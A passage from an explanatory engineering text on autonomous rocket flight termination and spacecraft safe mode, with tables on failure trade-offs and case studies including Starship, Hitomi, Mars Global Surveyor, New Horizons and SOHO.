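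NASA also developed software for companies that did not want to build their own. *NASA releases autonomous flight termination unit software to industry* (Eggers, 2022) describes an early release for use at all US ranges, with certification due the following month. Raymond, by then head of the Space Force, required autonomous systems for launches from its ranges by 2025. SpaceX and Blue Origin already had them when Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the deadline, while United Launch Alliance planned to introduce one on its new Vulcan rocket.

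The written standards took longer. According to NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy*, in November 2015, fifteen months before the Falcon 9 flight, the ranges' common standard for termination systems still had no software requirements of its own, only references to other documents. An FAA advisory circular (2025) on how to show that a flight safety system complies with the agency's rules also left out the software in the components.

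### What people still do

Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the Air Force wing that ran the Florida range in 2017, said its staff still developed the rules and loaded them as data files, which "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process".

In the American system, a common core program applies the rules, a second layer of software connects it to a particular rocket, and a separate data file contains the limits for one mission. NASA studied this architecture in 2024, when it was the only one the Space Force had approved. Engineers can test the shared core program once, very thoroughly, but a flaw in it could affect several companies' rockets. The data file is new for each mission, and an error in it would reach every processor. Voting among the processors would not catch the error, because they would all produce the same wrong answer.

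Staff therefore test the file in simulations before launch. Bull and Lanzi describe a facility that feeds artificial sensor signals to the real hardware and randomly varies the rocket's trajectory and performance. The tests must show that the system ends dangerous flights and lets acceptable ones continue.

People also decide whether to launch. They confirm that the right file is on board, that ships and aircraft are clear, and that the weather is acceptable. Holding the countdown is the last intervention that has minor consequences, and the onboard system can also signal for a hold. In NASA's prototype, each processor had to send a ready signal, so a fault could stop the launch. People use telemetry to follow the flight and investigate it afterwards, but public safety no longer depends on it.

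### Destroying a good rocket, sparing a bad one

A termination system can fail to fire when it should or fire when it should not, and protecting against one failure often makes the other more likely. Suppose each processor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of each kind of failure, and that the processors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to destroy a bad rocket | Destroys a good one |
|---|---|---|
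| One processor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, either can fire | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Three, two must agree | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

Adding a second processor that can trigger destruction on its own makes the public much safer but doubles the risk of destroying a healthy rocket. Requiring two of three processors to agree reduces both risks, but the third processor adds weight and cost. If the rocket's satellite is the only thing at stake, range safety staff have good reason to accept some risk of destroying a healthy rocket, since the owner can replace the satellite.

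Human officers have both failed to destroy an off-course rocket and ended a flight unnecessarily. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course immediately after liftoff and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket carried a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the pad. In May 2017, a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing contact. The company traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment. An onboard system with its own sensors would not have needed that data link.

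Software may also act too quickly. The Israeli Arrow missile used automatic termination in parts of its flight where the corridor was too narrow for a human to react in time. The system destroyed one missile during a test, and the National Research Council noted that some people believed a human operator could have avoided this.

The first flight of Kairos, a small solid-fuel rocket built by the Japanese company Space One, ended in a similar way on 13 March 2024, when the rocket destroyed itself about five seconds after liftoff. Space One later said that the first stage had produced less thrust than predicted, so the rocket's speed fell below the range the onboard system accepted. On this account, the software applied its rule correctly, and the mistake was in a prediction made by people. An officer might have tolerated a rocket that was slightly slow but otherwise flying normally. But three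 to five seconds of reaction time would have used up most of the flight, and a slow rocket full of propellant just above its launch site is dangerous. The easier remedy was a better estimate of the thrust, or wider limits if the safety analysis allowed them.

### Starship, April 2023

On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, the software correctly decided to destroy the rocket, but the rocket did not break up immediately. According to the FAA's letter to SpaceX, quoted by the Texas news site MyRGV, the autonomous system issued a destruct command after Starship left its expected path, and the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds, during which the largest rocket ever flown tumbled through the air.

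SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the charges had taken far too long to rupture the tanks and the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. He also thought the thicker air lower down had helped to break up the rocket. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but a similar delay just after liftoff could have endangered people on the ground.

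Removing the officer therefore made little difference on this flight, because the delay from the charges was about ten times the time saved. An officer with a radio command would have set off the same charges and waited just as long. Engineers usually test sensors, software and voting circuits together in simulation, but they have to establish separately that the explosives can break the vehicle, especially when it is much larger than earlier ones.

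The flight also supports the rule that a termination system should be independent of the rest of the rocket. According to Fortune (2023), SpaceX found that fires caused by leaking propellant eventually cut the connection to the main flight computer. The termination system still issued its command.

The FAA (2023) closed the investigation in September with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the autonomous system. The licence had covered only one launch, and SpaceX had to show the FAA that it had carried out the corrective actions before it could fly again. On the second flight, the system ended the upper stage's flight "per flight safety rules", according to an FAA statement quoted by MyRGV.

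### With a crew aboard

Flight termination systems are built to protect the public, and on uncrewed flights the rocket is expendable. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that designers of uncrewed systems generally worry more about failing to destroy a rocket than about destroying one by mistake. They apply this priority even to small units of software, so many unrecoverable errors lead to destruction. On a crewed flight, no single fault is allowed to cause the rocket's destruction.

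An earlier NASA bulletin (2023) goes further for the circuits that fire the explosives, which must tolerate two faults without going off by accident. Adding a second complete termination system doesn't help, because either one could destroy the rocket (second row of the table above), so the protection has to be inside each unit. Military range rules also require safeguards against accidental firing, but some of these safeguards may end when the ground crew leaves the pad. The Space Force does not require anyone to monitor the "fire" circuits in flight, because an accidental explosion then would not threaten the public or the launch staff. Such an explosion would, however, kill the astronauts before their escape system could carry them away.

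The system also has to give the crew time to escape before it destroys the rocket. If the capsule needs three seconds to get clear and the engines keep burning, the impact point in the earlier example travels another 6 kilometres, so analysts have to move the destruct line back by that much. Cutting the thrust first avoids most of this shift, because the impact point then nearly stops moving. This works with liquid-fuel engines, but a solid booster can't simply be switched off.

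Astronauts used to see the human officer as someone who might spare them. Bob Cabana, a former Shuttle commander who was running the Kennedy Space Center in 2017, recalled that crews, who had no escape rocket on the Shuttle, visited the safety officers before a launch to show them pictures of their children. Yet Cabana thought a well-designed automatic system would be safer for a crew. He argued that an officer who sees a rocket approach the edge of its corridor may destroy it when it is already steering back, while a computer can follow the correction and wait. His argument is sound if the sensors and limits are right, and it is strengthened by the computer's faster reactions, which leave more room for a correction.

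The argument for a human veto is that automatic systems are sometimes wrong. People in the control room may know that a sensor has been unreliable all morning, or notice that every processor is applying a limit that makes no sense. With a crew aboard, even a rare mistake would be terrible. But the safety officer would have to recognise the mistake and send a signal within the few seconds allowed for escape, which is about as long as the officer takes to react. If the rocket were over the horizon, the signal might not arrive. A veto would also allow someone to spare a rocket that ought to be destroyed, as apparently happened in China in 1996.

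NASA's 2024 bulletin requires designers to consider what people should be able to see, command and override at each point in the launch sequence, but it does not settle whether they should have a veto. A veto makes most sense where the design already includes a delay long enough for a person to act, and very little sense in the first seconds after liftoff. The 2019 presentation mentions another possibility for crewed flights, in which the system advises the crew instead of acting as the main means of termination. That would keep the decision with people but lose the seconds that automation was meant to save.

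French regulations, as Gente and Hirth describe them, generally require that a safety officer be able to end a flight manually even if the rocket has an autonomous system. This helps protect the public if the software fails to act, but it does not let the officer stop the software from destroying a crewed rocket by mistake.

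## Safe mode: how a spacecraft retreats when something fails

Unlike a rocket, a spacecraft in trouble can usually retreat to safe mode, and fairly often does. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses an earlier database by Imken and others that lists 240 entries into safe mode by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each.

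Safe mode protects a spacecraft by stopping its work, so engineers prefer to handle small faults less drastically. Fault management is the set of onboard functions that detect a failure, isolate it and, where possible, recover from it. These functions normally apply the least disruptive remedy first.

### One failed sensor, step by step

Suppose a satellite works out its orientation by comparing its star tracker's pictures with a star catalogue, and carries a spare tracker. The first tracker stops giving usable readings. Gyroscopes, which measure rotation, can fill the gap for a while, but their errors grow with time. The costs in the table are illustrative.

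| Step | What the onboard software does | What this can cure | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Rejects the bad reading and asks for another | A brief disturbance | Less than a second |
| Switch to the spare unit | Turns on the second tracker | A broken tracker | A minute or two of less accurate pointing |
| Reconfigure the subsystem | Moves the sensors to spare wiring and electronics | A fault in parts that both trackers share | Several minutes of observations |
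| Restart the computer | Reloads the software from a stored copy | Corrupted working memory or a frozen program | Perhaps the rest of the day's schedule |
| Enter safe mode | Uses simple Sun sensors to face the Sun | Nothing, but the satellite no longer needs a tracker | All observations |
| Wait for the ground | Stays powered, warm and in contact | Faults that need a human diagnosis | Hours or days |

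In this case, the cause is an error in the star catalogue that both trackers use. Retrying doesn't help. The spare tracker fails in the same way, because spare hardware protects a satellite against a broken part but not against an error that both copies share. The restart then loads the same faulty catalogue. Safe mode works because it uses Sun sensors, which don't need a catalogue. Engineers on the ground can then find the error and send a corrected copy.

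Retrying comes first because many faults in space are temporary. In *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware*, Reistle and Hamlin (2026), of NASA, distinguish radiation that destroys a component from radiation that only upsets it. An upset component is unavailable until it recovers, usually after a short time, and it may be upset again later in the mission. If the software stopped using each unit after its first upset, the spacecraft would soon run out of spares.

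ECSS requires this step-by-step approach. Software must handle a failure at the lowest possible level and pass it upwards only if that level cannot deal with it. The highest level is the ground. A spacecraft may enter safe mode only when the failure affects a function that is critical to the whole spacecraft, so a broken camera would not normally be enough. But if a failed unit endangers the rest of the spacecraft, for example by draining the power supply, the software must switch it off without trying gentler remedies first.

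Two faulty units could trap the software in a loop. If the second tracker fails and the software returns to the first, which fails again, the software might keep switching between them until the battery is empty. ECSS forbids such loops and does not let a subsystem return by itself to a unit already suspected of being faulty. A restart of the whole spacecraft may still bring a suspect unit back into use.

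The steps also have to fit into the time available. If the gyroscopes can hold the satellite's orientation for 20 minutes, and the steps through the restart take ten, the satellite begins its retreat with a good estimate of where it is pointing. If those steps took 40 minutes, it would have to search for the Sun first, perhaps on a partly drained battery.

All of this depends on detecting the fault. ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, and gives the example of a check that uses different sensors. If the control software has the wrong figure for the spacecraft's orientation and the check uses the same figure, the check will not detect the error.

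### Choosing a trigger limit

Engineers have to decide how far a measurement may stray before the software acts. ECSS asks for limits that avoid false alarms without compromising safety, so there should be a clear margin between a measurement's normal range and its limit. ECSS also forbids the software from responding to a single sample.

Suppose a satellite reads its Sun sensor once a second, and one reading in 100,000 is wrong. With 86,400 readings a day, a rule that responds to single readings would cause a false alarm on most days. If the rule needs two wrong readings in a row, and the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 300 years. Waiting for the second reading delays the response by one second. In practice, glare or radiation can spoil many readings in a row, so the software may have to wait longer or check a second sensor.

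The limit is harder to choose. Suppose the satellite has ten years of service left, each false alarm interrupts service for two days, and the limit is on the angle between the solar panels and the Sun. The alarm rates and chances of loss below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Limit | False alarms per year | Service lost to them | Yearly chance of losing the satellite because the alarm comes too late | Average service lost that way | Total per year |
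|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4 | 8 days | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 days | 8.4 days |
| 30° | 0.5 | 1 day | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 days | 4.7 days |
| 60° | 0.05 | 0.1 days | 1 in 100 | 36.5 days | 36.6 days |

The fifth column multiplies the chance of losing the satellite by the 3,650 days of service that would be lost with it. The middle limit is the best of the three, although a designer would choose 10 degrees to minimize missed alarms alone, or 60 to minimize interruptions alone.

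The figures in the table don't include any risk from safe mode itself. If each retreat had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the satellite, four false alarms a year would mean losing another 14.6 days on average, more than the interruptions themselves take up. A very cautious limit can therefore make a satellite less safe, because the satellite enters safe mode more often and its operators have rarely been able to test that mode in orbit.

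The outage does not always last two days. Pujari and colleagues define it as lasting until the spacecraft resumes normal work, so its length depends on how quickly the ground team responds. A team that works only on weekdays should probably tolerate fewer false alarms than one that is always on duty.

### What a safe state has to guarantee

A spacecraft in safe mode needs power, a tolerable temperature, a stable orientation and a working radio link. Engineers can design for each, but only by assuming that certain equipment and data will still be good after an unknown failure.

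The spacecraft will have enough power only if its solar panels can still turn towards the Sun and its batteries can still charge. Its temperature depends on its heaters and on which side faces the Sun. Someone has to check beforehand that no sensitive part will overheat or freeze in that position, and the result may change as the spacecraft ages or moves to a different orbit.

A stable orientation requires a sensor that can find the Sun and a way to turn the spacecraft. Integral's safe mode was useless without working thrusters. The rules can also be wrong for a particular failure. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) draws on simulations run after that spacecraft was lost. In these simulations, a suspected propellant leak would have made it rotate.

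A satellite near the Earth can communicate through antennas that cover nearly every direction. A distant spacecraft may need to aim a narrow beam, so it has to know where the Earth is. ECSS requires two-way contact to be permanently available in safe mode, but a healthy spacecraft may be unable to report its condition if it points its antenna the wrong way.

The four needs can also conflict. Turning the spacecraft to point its solar panels in the best direction may put a battery in sunlight, and turning it to point the antenna may move the panels away from the Sun. Testing each guarantee separately would not reveal these conflicts.

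ECSS requires safe mode to reach a stable, safe condition from any starting condition. Safe mode must not depend on values left over from the previous mode, since these may have caused the problem. The spacecraft may, however, keep some saved data, such as the Earth's predicted position. Designers must also keep the number of different safe configurations small, which leaves fewer to test.

If a spacecraft can't reach safe mode, perhaps because a solar flare has blinded its star trackers or several units have failed, it must fall back to a simpler survival mode. In that mode it may send only a radio signal without data. By default, it keeps trying to return to safe mode.

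A spacecraft in safe mode must be able to survive a set number of days without contact. Its fault management has to keep working throughout, because another part may fail during that time. A spacecraft that holds its orientation with thrusters needs enough fuel for those days, and one that relies on batteries during each pass through the Earth's shadow must be able to recharge them on every orbit.

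### Events that cannot wait

Safe mode depends on the mission being able to stop for a while. In April 2025, NASA's Juno spacecraft entered safe mode twice during its 71st close pass of Jupiter, about an hour before the closest point and again 45 minutes after it. *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that the spacecraft behaved as designed. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the fly-by, so Juno lost observations, but it was already in orbit and would make another close pass.

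A spacecraft arriving at a planet has no such second chance. It has to slow down near its closest approach, or it will fly past. If it stops its engine halfway through and turns to face the Sun, it may be safe but fail to enter orbit. Operators cannot step in in time either. A radio signal takes roughly 5 to 12 minutes to travel between Mercury and Earth, so receiving one message and sending one command could use up most of a half-hour burn, even without the time needed to diagnose the fault.

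Mission teams can respond to this by suppressing safe mode during the burn. The spacecraft then ignores faults that would normally stop the burn, because teams would rather have a damaged spacecraft in orbit than a healthy one that has missed the planet. But continuing the burn with a fault such as a leaking engine might destroy the spacecraft. ECSS bans planned operations that require operators to block safe mode, explicitly including critical operations.

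The alternative is a fail-operational design, in which the spacecraft can continue its mission after a failure without first entering safe mode. For example, a second computer may run alongside the first and take over an engine burn within moments. If the spacecraft has to restart a computer, it can resume the burn and extend it to make up for the lost time. ECSS applies the same principle to critical power-control functions, which may switch to a spare path but must never switch off. It also requires that ground controllers be able to send a spacecraft directly from safe mode into a mode for changing its orbit, to save time when a manoeuvre is urgent.

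Fail-operational design needs more hardware and much more testing, and it may still fail. Mission planners can also choose a path that tolerates an interrupted burn. On 21 November 2026 BepiColombo, a joint European and Japanese mission, began a burn to enter orbit around Mercury. HotNews.ro's *După opt ani de drum, BepiColombo a intrat pe orbita celei mai* (2026) reported that ESA had announced a 37-minute burn. A software incident shortened it, according to Libnanews' *BepiColombo enters orbit around Mercury* (2026), and when the signal returned, controllers found the spacecraft in a protective mode.

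BepiColombo had nevertheless entered orbit. It was circling Mercury in about 75 hours instead of the planned 58, which by Kepler's third law means an orbit about 19 per cent larger on average:

(75 / 58)^(2/3) ≈ 1.19

The spacecraft had approached slowly enough for Mercury's gravity to capture it, which probably left more room for error than a fast arrival would have. ESA adjusted the later manoeuvres without adding a burn and kept the planned date for separating the mission's two probes.

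Some missions cannot tolerate long interruptions even if they have no single critical moment. Pujari and colleagues studied a proposed Mars orbiter with electric engines, which push so weakly that they may have to run for weeks or months. Each retreat to safe mode stops the engines, and the missed thrust can lengthen the journey. Designers can plan for extra propellant and time, or make retreats rarer and shorter.

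### Mars Global Surveyor, 2006

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had operated for ten years when controllers lost contact with it in November 2006. Its safe state, which NASA called contingency mode, had worked before. Earlier in the mission, project manager Tom Thorpe said the spacecraft had entered it four times in six months and that the team had restored communications each time, SpaceNews reported.

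NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to a harmless discrepancy. The spacecraft had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005 operators updated the direction the main antenna should point in contingency mode, but entered it with slightly different precision in each system. A later memory readout revealed the difference, and in June 2006 the team tried to correct it but sent the new data to the wrong memory addresses.

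This mistake removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. Nothing happened for five months because the spacecraft did not need to use either value.

On 2 November, a command to turn the panels away from the Sun to control their temperature drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software wrongly identified a stuck joint. During a 13-minute contact, the operators received numerous alarms, but telemetry also showed the panel moving freely on its spare drive, with no sign of immediate danger. They called in engineers immediately. At the next contact, about two hours later, the operators could not detect the normal signal.

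By then the spacecraft had turned to its contingency orientation, which exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery's radiator, which should have carried heat away, was pointing at the Sun, according to an official quoted by SpaceNews. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging the battery too early on every orbit. The other battery could not power the whole spacecraft alone, and both ran out, probably within 12 hours.

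Twelve hours might have been enough for people to help, since Integral's controllers had about half as long. But the main antenna was pointing away from the Earth, so operators did not know that a battery was overheating. They sent commands repeatedly without success. They discovered only later that radio-science equipment on the ground had recorded a signal too faint for the main receivers a few hours after the first alarms.

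The software carried out its retreat largely as written, and the retreat destroyed a spacecraft whose solar panel was healthy. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the programmed safety response did not include a check that the orientation was thermally safe. Engineers therefore have to test a safe state as a whole, including its effect on every battery, and a spacecraft should keep checking the result after entering that state. With a rule for recognising a battery heating up in sunlight, this spacecraft could have tried another orientation. The board's planned recommendations included examining other spacecraft's contingency modes for overheating and reviewing unusual changes to stored data more thoroughly before sending them.

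The board also found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. NASA had reduced budgets and staff as it extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

### Hitomi, 2016

The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016. It broke apart on 26 March, before regular observations began. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the events from telemetry and simulations, because the satellite was out of contact at the decisive moments.

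Early that morning, Hitomi turned towards a new target. At about 04:10 Japanese time, its star tracker briefly delivered data and then dropped out. The control software had just reset its estimate of the gyroscopes' error. After a reset, the estimate normally rose briefly and then settled as star readings arrived, but without them it stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The software therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was turning, and it used the reaction wheels to counter that rotation, which made the satellite start to turn.

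The star tracker recovered about four minutes later, too late to correct the error. The software rejected any star reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, a rule meant to filter out occasional noise. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error had passed that limit in less than three minutes, so the software rejected the tracker's correct readings. Hitomi had a second star tracker, but the team was not yet using it for control because they had not finished adjusting the trackers' settings.

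Hitomi also carried Sun sensors that could have revealed the error. Its designers chose not to use them to detect a wrong orientation because they feared unnecessary retreats that would interrupt observations. The sensors were accurate only up to 20 degrees from the Sun, and normal observations could take the satellite 30 degrees away. The failure check instead used the control software's own estimate of the Sun's direction, so it detected no error as the panels turned away from the Sun. The ECSS rule on independent detection is meant to prevent this weakness.

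The designers had also discussed an automatic alarm for when the software stopped using a star tracker's data. They left this to operators on the ground, but did not communicate the procedure properly. Telemetry from three passes, the first at 05:49 and the last ending at 10:04, showed an abnormal orientation, and two of them also showed low power in sunlight, but nobody intervened. The team had planned only distance measurements at the overseas stations, and had not arranged to check the satellite after its turn.

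Meanwhile, the reaction wheels kept accumulating momentum. Magnetic coils should have removed it, but they too depended on the wrong orientation. Shortly after the last pass, the wheels reached their limit, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to find and face the Sun, but the thruster settings were wrong.

Operators had uploaded the settings on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed its balance. The software uses a table of coefficients to convert each requested turn into a firing time for each of four thrusters. All the coefficients for turns in the negative direction should have been positive, since a thruster cannot fire for less than no time, but some went up with minus signs. In JAXA's simplified example, a request for a negative turn about one axis should fire thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 units each:

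correct firing times = (0, 100, 0, 100)

with the wrong signs = (0, −100, 0, −100)

To save fuel, the software then subtracts the smallest of the four numbers from all of them:

(0, −100, 0, −100) − (−100) = (100, 0, 100, 0)

Thrusters 1 and 3 fired instead of 2 and 4, turning Hitomi the opposite way. The firing meant to slow the rotation sped it up, so the software commanded an even stronger correction. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second and the boom at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. The satellite broke up at around 10:40, roughly half an hour after entering safe mode.

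The wrong signs came from a manual step in which an operator at a support company had to copy numbers from one software tool to another and remove the minus signs. The operator had used the tools before but was new to this task, and there was no manual. The company was busy that day, partly because the change was not in the operating plan. A colleague was asked verbally to run a simulation but not told that new thruster settings needed checking, and nobody verified the result. JAXA then ordered the upload without noticing the omission.

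More care might have caught the error, but JAXA notes that human error can't be reduced to zero. Its new rules require operators either to use settings that engineers verified before launch or to test new ones on a simulator. These checks matter especially for safe mode, because daily operations don't use its settings. Hitomi flew for 27 days with the faulty table, and Mars Global Surveyor for five months with its corrupted values, before using them in an emergency.

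JAXA also concluded that Hitomi's requirements covered good observing conditions in detail but included little about safety. The designers wanted the satellite to keep operating through faults and avoid unnecessary retreats to safe mode, much as a fail-operational spacecraft does. Continuing through faults is well justified during an orbit insertion, but an observatory can nearly always observe its target another day.

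The decision to retreat needs a measurement independent of the system that may have failed, such as a Sun sensor reading or the power from the solar panels. If Hitomi had started out facing the Sun and carried a wider sensor with a limit of 30 degrees, the alarm would have come after about an hour and a half instead of six hours. JAXA's analysis suggests that the satellite could then have recovered with its reaction wheels, without firing a thruster. But the wrong thruster settings would have stayed on board and taken effect in the next emergency that needed the thrusters.

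## Restarting after a retreat

Hitomi broke up about half an hour after entering safe mode, before anyone could begin a recovery. Operators of most spacecraft have more time. Onboard software may retry an operation or restart a computer without approval from the ground, but ECSS requires the ground to control recovery from safe mode, so a person decides when the spacecraft leaves it. Once commanded to leave, the spacecraft must complete the change to a normal mode without further help, which matters if the pass ends halfway through.

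### From the first signal to normal service

| Step | What software may do alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Regain contact | Switch on a transmitter, change antennas, keep trying to get from survival mode to safe mode | Which ground antennas to use, and where and when to listen |
| Save the evidence | Record the readings and events around the fault | What to download first |
| Find the cause | Report which check failed and what it measured | Which explanation fits the evidence |
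| Restore functions in order | Carry out each commanded change | Which units to trust, and when to start |
| Test | Compare readings with limits | Whether an odd reading is acceptable |
| Return to service | Run the new schedule | Whether to resume, and which protections to turn back on |

Operators save the evidence early because recovery can destroy it. A restart wipes the computer's working memory, and records of new events may overwrite older ones. ECSS therefore requires software to store data about a restart, known as a death report, in memory that keeps its contents without power. The reason for entering safe mode must also appear in live telemetry.

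Downloading the records may be slow, because a spacecraft in safe mode often has only a weak radio link. At 1,000 bits per second, a record of 10 million bits takes nearly three hours. Operators under pressure may be tempted to skip the download. ECSS asks designers to make even the lowest data rate high enough for the ground to complete a recovery within a set time.

Each function comes back after the ones it depends on. Power and temperature come first, then the computer, the sensors and wheels that control orientation, the main antenna, and finally the instruments. Switching on one unit at a time helps operators identify the likely cause if the fault returns. ECSS also recommends that operators be able to run and check a backup computer before giving it control.

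### Why a restart can repeat the fault

A restart does not help if it reloads the error, as with the faulty star catalogue described earlier. It also does not remove harmful commands from the schedule. It can even bring back an old fault if engineers corrected the software only in working memory, because the restart reloads the uncorrected stored copy. Correcting only working memory is useful for trying out a fix that engineers doubt, but dangerous if everyone has forgotten that the fix was temporary.

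ECSS requires a spacecraft to come out of every restart in the same known electrical state, so that the result is predictable. It also requires room for at least two complete copies of the software for each processor. Operators on the ground can choose which copy loads next, so they can return to the old version if a new one keeps crashing.

Software also needs a limit on how often it tries. Suppose a share s of all faults is temporary, and a restart clears a temporary fault with probability r but never a permanent one. After k failed restarts, the probability that the fault is permanent is

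P(permanent) = (1 − s) / (1 − s + s(1 − r)ᵏ)

The table uses invented values of s = 0.8 and r = 0.9.

| Restart | Chance that it works if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the fault is permanent if this one fails too |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 71% |
| Second | 26% | 96% |
| Third | 3.5% | 99.6% |

The first restart is well worth trying and the second probably is, but a third would mostly waste battery charge. The software has to keep its count of restarts in memory that survives a restart, or the count will reset to zero each time and never reach the limit. It should also clear the count after a period of normal running. Otherwise three unrelated radiation upsets in ten years could use up all the attempts.

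Settings that operators change during a recovery must also survive restarts. A restart that switched a faulty protection back on could send the spacecraft straight back to safe mode. This is another reason for the ECSS rule that, in normal modes, protections the ground has disabled stay off until the ground enables them.

### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, NASA's New Horizons was ten days from Pluto, which it would pass only once. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) gives the mission team's account of what happened that day. Compressing science data while writing the fly-by commands to permanent memory overloaded the main computer. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth.

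Ground controllers lost the signal at about 2 p.m. Eastern time. Engineers knew that the backup computer would need about an hour to start transmitting, so they listened for its signal at that time and found it without having to search. Contact resumed at 3:15 p.m., according to Astronomy magazine.

A signal took nine hours to make the round trip, according to NASA. The team had about 69 hours between renewed contact and the start of the fly-by commands on 7 July, enough for seven exchanges in which each command depended on the last reply. Alan Stern, the mission's chief scientist, decided to stop all observations until the spacecraft was ready. The team loaded the fly-by commands onto the main computer, verified them, and finished compressing the data. Lakdawalla reports that the team lost 30 of 496 planned observations because of the pause, none of them needed for the mission's main goals.

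NASA found a timing flaw in the commands but no fault in the hardware or software. An automatic restart that resumed both tasks together would probably have overloaded the computer again. People could see that the tasks had to run separately and judge that taking distant pictures of Pluto mattered less than being ready to take close ones.

The spacecraft had waited for people when it had three days to spare, but during the fly-by itself nobody on Earth could have helped in time. The team had therefore planned an "encounter mode", in which the spacecraft would respond to such a fault by restarting its computer and rejoining the schedule within about seven minutes, instead of entering safe mode. They also planned each of the most important observations twice, far enough apart that one restart could not spoil both.

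### SOHO, 1998

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint ESA and NASA mission, had observed the Sun for two years when its operators lost contact with it on 25 June 1998. The investigation report, NASA/ESA (1998), found nothing wrong on board before the emergency. Mistakes on the ground caused the loss, and several of them were made during the recovery.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll, the rotation about the axis that pointed at the Sun. Safe mode used gyroscope A to control the roll. Gyroscope B triggered an alarm if the spacecraft rolled too fast, and the computer used C in normal thruster operations. Because gyroscopes wear out, the team had begun to stop A when it was not needed. A software function was meant to start A again if SOHO entered safe mode, but a rewritten command sequence left that function switched off. The person who rewrote the sequence did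 not know the system well enough, and nobody outside the operations team knew of the change.

A separate error made B report 20 times the true roll, which triggered safe mode.

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:16, 24 June | The false reading from B triggers safe mode |
| 21:25 | Operators begin the recovery, having missed that A has stopped |
| 22:20 | The computer takes control of the thrusters, using A |
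| 22:35 | SOHO rolls too fast, and B correctly triggers safe mode |
| 23:21 | Operators begin a second recovery |
| 23:53 | They switch off B |
| 00:20, 25 June | The computer takes control again, still using A |
| 00:38 | SOHO has turned more than 5 degrees from the Sun, which triggers safe mode a third time |
| 00:44 | The ground loses contact |

The stopped gyroscope deceived the computer through a routine correction. Every gyroscope reports a slight rotation even when it is still, so the software subtracts this drift from the reading. For A, the drift was about −0.58 degrees per hour. A stopped gyroscope reads zero, so the software calculated

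apparent roll = 0 − (−0.58) = 0.58 degrees per hour

After 15 minutes this had built up to a false error of about 0.15 degrees. The thrusters fired to correct it, but because gyro A still read zero, the calculated error never shrank and the thrusters kept spinning SOHO faster. Hitomi's software failed in much the same way 18 years later.

After the second retreat, gyro A showed no rotation and gyro B showed some. The operators decided that B was faulty, although the thruster firings and the Sun sensor readings could have shown them that it was working. They switched B off, which removed the alarm that had just worked. The rules required a formal review before anyone declared such an important part faulty, but nobody called one.

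Safe mode was meant to give the team at least 48 hours, but they began the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. SOHO had also stored the last three sets of telemetry from before each retreat. The written procedure required operators to read them first, but they did not. The old control centre could not display the data conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. According to the NASA/ESA board, the team would have prevented the loss if they had checked whether gyro A was spinning at any time in those five hours.

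It is less certain that SOHO could have waited the full 48 hours. With gyro A stopped, its safe mode was unstable, and after the second retreat the spacecraft was already rolling. But it still faced the Sun and had power, and operators would have needed less than two days to read three sets of telemetry.

The team had reason to hurry because it was working through a dense schedule of manoeuvres with no spare time and no extra staff. One of the few people who knew the spacecraft well was also dealing with conflicting simulations and a request from an instrument team. In March a similar shortcut had caused a second retreat but no damage. Bainbridge's worry about people who seldom handle emergencies applies here only in part, because this team had handled that one three months earlier and the experience had left them too confident.

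An automatic recovery might have done no better, because it would also have used the stopped gyroscope unless its designers had made it check that the gyroscope was running. But it would not have switched off gyroscope B on a hunch, and a retry limit would have ended the attempts while that alarm still worked.

People also recovered SOHO. ESA engineers thought the solar panels were turned away from the Sun but would get more light as the spacecraft moved along its orbit. In early August it began to send brief signals, Hellemans reported in The Independent. By December all its instruments were working, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998), but it had no spare roll gyroscope left, which made any later recovery riskier.

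### Satellites that could not leave safe mode

SOHO's operators left safe mode too soon. In February 2022, SpaceX had satellites that needed to leave and could not.

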